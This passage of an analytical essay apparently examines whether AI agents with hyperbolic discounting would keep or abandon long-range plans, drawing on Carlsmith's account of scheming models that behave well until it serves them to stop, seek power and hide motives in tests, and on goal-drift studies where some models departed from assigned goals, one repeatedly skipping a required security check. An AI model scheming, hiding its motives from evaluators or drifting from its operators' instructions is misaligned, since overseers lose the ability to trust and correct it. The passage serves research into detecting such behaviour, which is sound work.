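1. The plan has an early cost. At some step, the agent has to give up a nearer gain for the sake of a later one.
2. The agent weights outcomes by their delay, and the weights fall more steeply over short delays than over long ones.
3. At each step, the agent decides afresh, using the weights it has then.
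4. The agent can't bind its later steps in advance.
5. So when the nearer gain comes within reach, the agent will take it and abandon the plan.

The premises make this outcome possible but don't guarantee it, because it also depends on the amounts and dates. Suppose an agent with a k of 0.2 per day expects a reward of 1,000 on day 200 and knows it could take 60 on day 10 instead. On day 0 the 1,000 is worth 24.4 and the 60 is worth 20, so the agent plans to wait. On day 10 the 1,000 is still worth only 25.6, so it takes the 60. If the 60 had been available on day 0, the agent would have taken it immediately, without ever planning to wait. If the 60 became available only on day 122 or later, the agent would refuse it, because the 1,000 gains value as day 200 approaches and would by then be worth more than 60.

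Hyperbolic discounting can even preserve a long-range plan if the later reward is large enough. Carlsmith imagines a model that values every paperclip equally and could make a dozen now, or 10⁷⁰ if it eventually gained power. If gaining power takes ten years and k is 0.2 per day, a hyperbolic model divides the value of the later paperclips by 731, so they are still worth far more than a dozen now, even if success is very unlikely. An exponential discounter that takes off 5 per cent a day would value all 10⁷⁰ at far less than one paperclip, and would make the dozen now. The hyperbolic agent keeps the plan because its discount curve is so flat at long delays, and Ainslie bases his theory of self-control on the same feature.

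The first premise may not hold for a schemer, because developers reward good behaviour in training. Carlsmith compares a schemer to someone who makes widgets partly because they enjoy it, partly for good performance reviews and partly to earn money for charity. All three are reasons to make widgets, so the charitable plan requires little sacrifice.

The agent may instead be tempted to act too early. If the 60 stands for a premature attempt at the goal and the 100 for a later attempt with a better chance of success, an inconsistent agent will make the premature attempt. Foresight could make it act even earlier, as it does for the sophisticate who spends the cinema coupon on the mediocre film. Inconsistency would then spoil the plan, but the agent could still do harm.

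The second premise fails for an agent whose goal has no time weights. Such an agent ranks the 100 above the 60 on every day and never reverses its preference. Carlsmith thinks goals may not come with time limits by default. For example, a model trained on maths problems might want a problem solved even after the five minutes allowed for it are up. However, he considers the case for expecting completely time-neutral goals fairly weak. Measured discount rates don't answer the question, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues got very different values of k from the same model by different methods.

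It is also unclear how an agent would measure delay. Carlsmith distinguishes calendar time from "model time", which might be the number of steps an agent takes or the amount of text it processes. Suppose an agent with a k of 0.2 per step can take the 60 now or wait five days for the 100. If it takes one step a day, the 100 is worth 50 now, so it takes the 60. If it takes only one step in the five days, the 100 is worth 83.3, so it waits. An agent's operators could therefore change whether it reverses its preference by running it more or less often.

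The third premise, that the agent decides afresh, is doubtful for agents built on language models. They can usually see a record of their earlier steps, which may include a written plan. An agent that reads the plan on day 10 may still prefer the 60, so the plan helps only if the agent treats the question as settled, like Holton's person who doesn't reconsider a resolution. But an agent might also continue as before simply because its record is full of similar steps.

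As for the fourth premise, an agent might be able to choose an arrangement in which nobody will offer it the 60. It is less certain that it would, because only one of the four kinds of simulated learner that Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested ever precommitted. An agent could also follow a personal rule. It might have better reason than a person to treat today's choice as evidence about the next one, because the same program will make both choices in nearly the same way.

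### Why a capable agent might become consistent

Some people would conclude the opposite. Inconsistent agents do badly by their own standards, so training or the agent's own reasoning should remove the inconsistency as the agent becomes more capable.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example of how much an agent can lose by repeatedly changing its plan. The agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. It cares only about rewards at the current step and the next one. At the first step it decides to wait for the 2/3. At the second step it also takes the 3/4 into account, so it waits again. It waits forever and never collects anything. An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.95 per step would stop at the fourth step and collect 0.8.

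The agent that waits forever is naive. Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows its preferences will change and treats its later selves as other players in a game. In the waiting example, each self is willing to wait only if the next one will stop, so the first self can wait one step and rely on the second to collect the 2/3. In another example, an agent could start a plan worth 9 to it, but it foresees that it would abandon the plan at the second step and get only 5, so it takes a certain 8 instead. An inconsistent agent with enough foresight may avoid abandoning plans by not starting the ones it wouldn't finish.

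*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. This description fits the naive agent but not the sophisticated one, which anticipates its actions correctly and would still like its later selves to act differently.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps its plans in every possible environment if and only if the weights it uses at each later time are its original weights multiplied by a constant. If the weights depend only on delay, only exponential discounting meets this condition, as Strotz had found. But an agent can also stay consistent by attaching any weights to calendar dates and never revising them. For example, an agent is consistent if it cares equally about everything up to a fixed final date, but not if that date keeps moving so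 that it always looks the same number of steps ahead.

So a hyperbolic agent can be consistent without becoming exponential. With a k of 0.2, on day 10 it would still choose to wait for the 100 if it kept the weights it gave each date on day 0 instead of restarting its curve. It would also have a reason to fix those weights on day 0, since it would then expect to get the 100, worth 25 to it that day, instead of the 60, worth 20.

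However, which preference the agent keeps depends on when it fixes its weights. If it did so on day 9, it would value the 60 at 50 and the 100 at 45.5, and it would then consistently prefer the 60. Fixing the weights preserves the agent's preference at that moment, which may no longer match the original plan.

Fixing the weights on day 0 would also make the agent much more patient later. On day 95 it would give up an immediate 100 for anything above 101 the next day, whereas an agent that restarted its curve each day would demand more than 120. If a hyperbolic agent can make this change while it still favours a long-range plan, its original inconsistency won't stop it from following that plan later.

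It is less clear how strong the pressure towards consistency would be. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent whose discount weights change only slightly can lose only a little, as judged by its first plan. There would then be little pressure in training to remove a small inconsistency, and little reason for the agent to remove it. But the limit on the loss grows with the number of steps, and they construct a case in which the actual loss comes close to that limit. Small changes in weights could therefore cause a substantial loss over a very long plan.

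Much also depends on whether the agent meets situations that expose the inconsistency. Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which makes them inconsistent in theory but rarely seems to hurt their play, because few games are like the one with the growing reward. An agent vulnerable to a money pump loses no money if nobody offers it the trades.

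A capable agent might not have a single set of discount weights to make consistent. Carlsmith discusses "messy" goal-directedness, in which behaviour comes from a mix of habits, impulses and desires instead of one clearly stored goal. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's successful learner was inconsistent even though each of its parts discounted exponentially. A model with several motives that have different time horizons might be inconsistent for the same reason.

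Some writers expect such a model to reflect on its motives eventually and settle on one coherent, long-term goal, but Carlsmith doubts that this is likely. He points out that some people have little interest in such reflection, and that those who do reflect often still choose short-term goals.

### What training rewards and what the agent wants

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. This should create some pressure towards consistency within a training episode. If waiting for the 100 earns more reward than taking the 60, a model that plans to wait but then takes the 60 will earn less than one that keeps to its plan.

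The pressure extends only through what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the results of its actions. Training doesn't directly support goals that extend further, and it works against them if they lead the model to sacrifice reward within the episode. Month-long episodes could therefore teach a model to keep month-long plans. Carlsmith suggests they might also make it more used to thinking about distant consequences, but they don't directly reward it for keeping a ten-year plan.

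Many training methods also discount later rewards by a constant factor. A model trained with a factor of 0.95 does not necessarily discount by 5 per cent a step itself. The factor is part of the calculation that developers use to adjust the model, and models with quite different preferences can behave in the same way during training.

Suppose that in training the choice is always between 60 now and 100 in five steps. All four agents in the table wait for the 100, so training does not favour one over another. Later, they choose between 60 in 40 steps and 100 in 60 steps, and choose again when the 60 becomes available.

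| Agent's own weights | In training | New choice, 40 steps ahead | When the 60 is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | Waits | Prefers the 60 | Takes the 60 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 | Waits | Prefers the 100 | Waits |
| No time weights | Waits | Prefers the 100 | Waits |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 per step | Waits | Prefers the 100 | Takes the 60 |

Only the first agent discounts at the rate used in training, and only the last one reverses its preference. More varied training choices would rule out some of these agents, but they couldn't test delays longer than any in training.

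An experiment by Krueger and colleagues, described by Carlsmith, shows that a learner designed to ignore future rewards may still act as if they mattered. Simple learning programs played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which defecting earned more in the current episode, while cooperating made the next episode more rewarding. The programs ignored rewards in later episodes, so one would expect them to defect. Of the five programs whose results Carlsmith reproduces, three did, but the other two cooperated almost 90 per cent of the time. He thinks this happened because the programs averaged the rewards that had followed each action. Programs that cooperated had good episodes more often, which made cooperating look better than it was.

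This result shows that one can't infer a learner's effective horizon from its stated objective. However, it required particular settings, and it doesn't show that large models will acquire long-range goals.

### Forgetting, retraining and goal drift

An agent can also drop a plan without any preference reversal. It may lose track of the plan, in which case a reminder should be enough. It may learn something that makes the plan a bad idea, like the person who twists an ankle the day before she planned to exercise. Developers may change what it wants by retraining it, but a copy saved before the retraining should still keep to the plan.

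Researchers have mostly studied another possibility, goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. Their instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. During the simulation, the models received news and emails that favoured the other goal. The drift score compares their investments with those they made without this pressure, and ranges from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift).

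When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. When the instructions called it the "one and only goal" and told the models to ignore the other goal, drift nearly disappeared.

In another version, closer to a long-range plan, the models had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. Even with the stronger instructions, most models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

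To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Nearly all models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions explains little of the drift. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with random text, the models became more likely to drift as the number of such replies grew. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

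Newer models drift less on the original test, but some can still drift when they continue from the record of an agent that has drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models they tested. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

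In a harder version, the first phase lasted 32 steps, and the models took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after it should have switched goals. Only GPT-5.1 consistently fixed the whole portfolio within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks. That looks more like a failure to carry out a goal than a change of preference. The models recovered much better when the task was to order patients in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

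The record of past steps can also keep an agent on course. When GPT-4o mini continued a record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced, it drifted less than when it continued its own, though most of these differences were not significant. But an agent can also persist when it should change course. When Menon and colleagues changed a model's instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

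Copying earlier steps would help an agent carry out a plan that requires the same behaviour throughout, but hinder one that requires a change in behaviour after a long time. A schemer's plan requires such a change, because the model has to behave well for as long as that serves its goal and then stop. Carlsmith makes the related point that a schemer's good behaviour can't be entirely a fixed habit.

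Drift can also depend on what a model already values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks with a rule to follow. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code urged the models to do the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task. It did not show this drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The other two models rarely broke either rule, apart from one run in which Grok Code Fast 1 broke it every time.

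GPT-5 mini's behaviour changed as comments accumulated that appealed to something the model seems to value more than speed, but no reward was coming closer. No agent in these three studies chose between rewards due at different times, so the studies don't provide evidence of hyperbolic discounting. They do show that agents can abandon a goal for other reasons, which a test of preference reversal would have to rule out. They also concern goals that researchers put in the instructions, and a goal acquired in training might be more or less stable.

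### A test for preference reversal in agents

A better test would repeat the choice suggested earlier, between 60 points at step 10 and 100 points at step 15, and also let the agent commit in advance. The agent could spend the points on extra attempts at its task. After it chooses at step 0, researchers would offer to bind it to the 100 points for a price, which they would vary between runs. If it isn't bound, it would choose again at step 10.

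The price helps to show whether the agent expects to change its mind. A sophisticated agent with a k of 0.2 per step would accept as little as 80 points at step 15 in return for being bound. An agent that expects to wait should pay nothing. The researchers could cancel some purchases at random, refund the price and make the second offer anyway, to see what the buyers would have done without being bound.

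The researchers could also compare the AI agent with a fresh copy of itself, which is impossible with people. At step 10, the copy would face the same choice, with the same points and the same work done but no record of the earlier decision.

| Agent that prefers the 100 at step 0 | Pays to be bound? | Original agent at step 10 | Fresh copy at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | No | Waits | Waits |
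| Inconsistent and naive | No | Takes the 60 | Takes the 60 |
| Inconsistent and sophisticated | Yes | Takes the 60 | Takes the 60 |
| Hyperbolic, but keeps plans it has adopted | No | Waits | Takes the 60 |

Without the fresh copy, the first and last agents would look the same. The last row would also fit a hyperbolic agent that had fixed its weights to the dates at step 0.

The researchers would have to rule out other reasons for a switch. They could remind the agent of its earlier choice, avoid retraining it and keep the text between the two offers neutral. At step 10, they could also ask some copies to choose between 60 points at step 20 and 100 at step 25. These rewards are as far away as the original ones were at step 0, so a switch would suggest drift or random variation rather than an effect of the 60 points being closer. They could also offer to bind the agent to the 60 for the same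 price. An agent that accepts both offers, like the gym members who took contracts to exercise both more and less, probably isn't showing foresight.

Testing one pair of rewards wouldn't be enough, because a patient agent may reverse its preference only when the gap between the rewards is longer. With a k of 0.02 per step, an agent would always wait for the 100 unless it came at least 34 steps after the 60. Researchers would need to try many gaps and repeat each choice in different wordings and orders.

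Even a well-designed test might not reveal how an agent would treat a goal it had learned in training. The agent may care little about points. It may also recognise the test, as Menon and colleagues saw in some of their transcripts. Carlsmith expects a schemer to hide its motives in tests meant to reveal them. If an agent kept taking the 60 after planning to wait, and other explanations had been ruled out, that would be good evidence that its preferences can reverse. If it waited every time, it might still abandon a plan if the reward were more distant or the temptation stronger.
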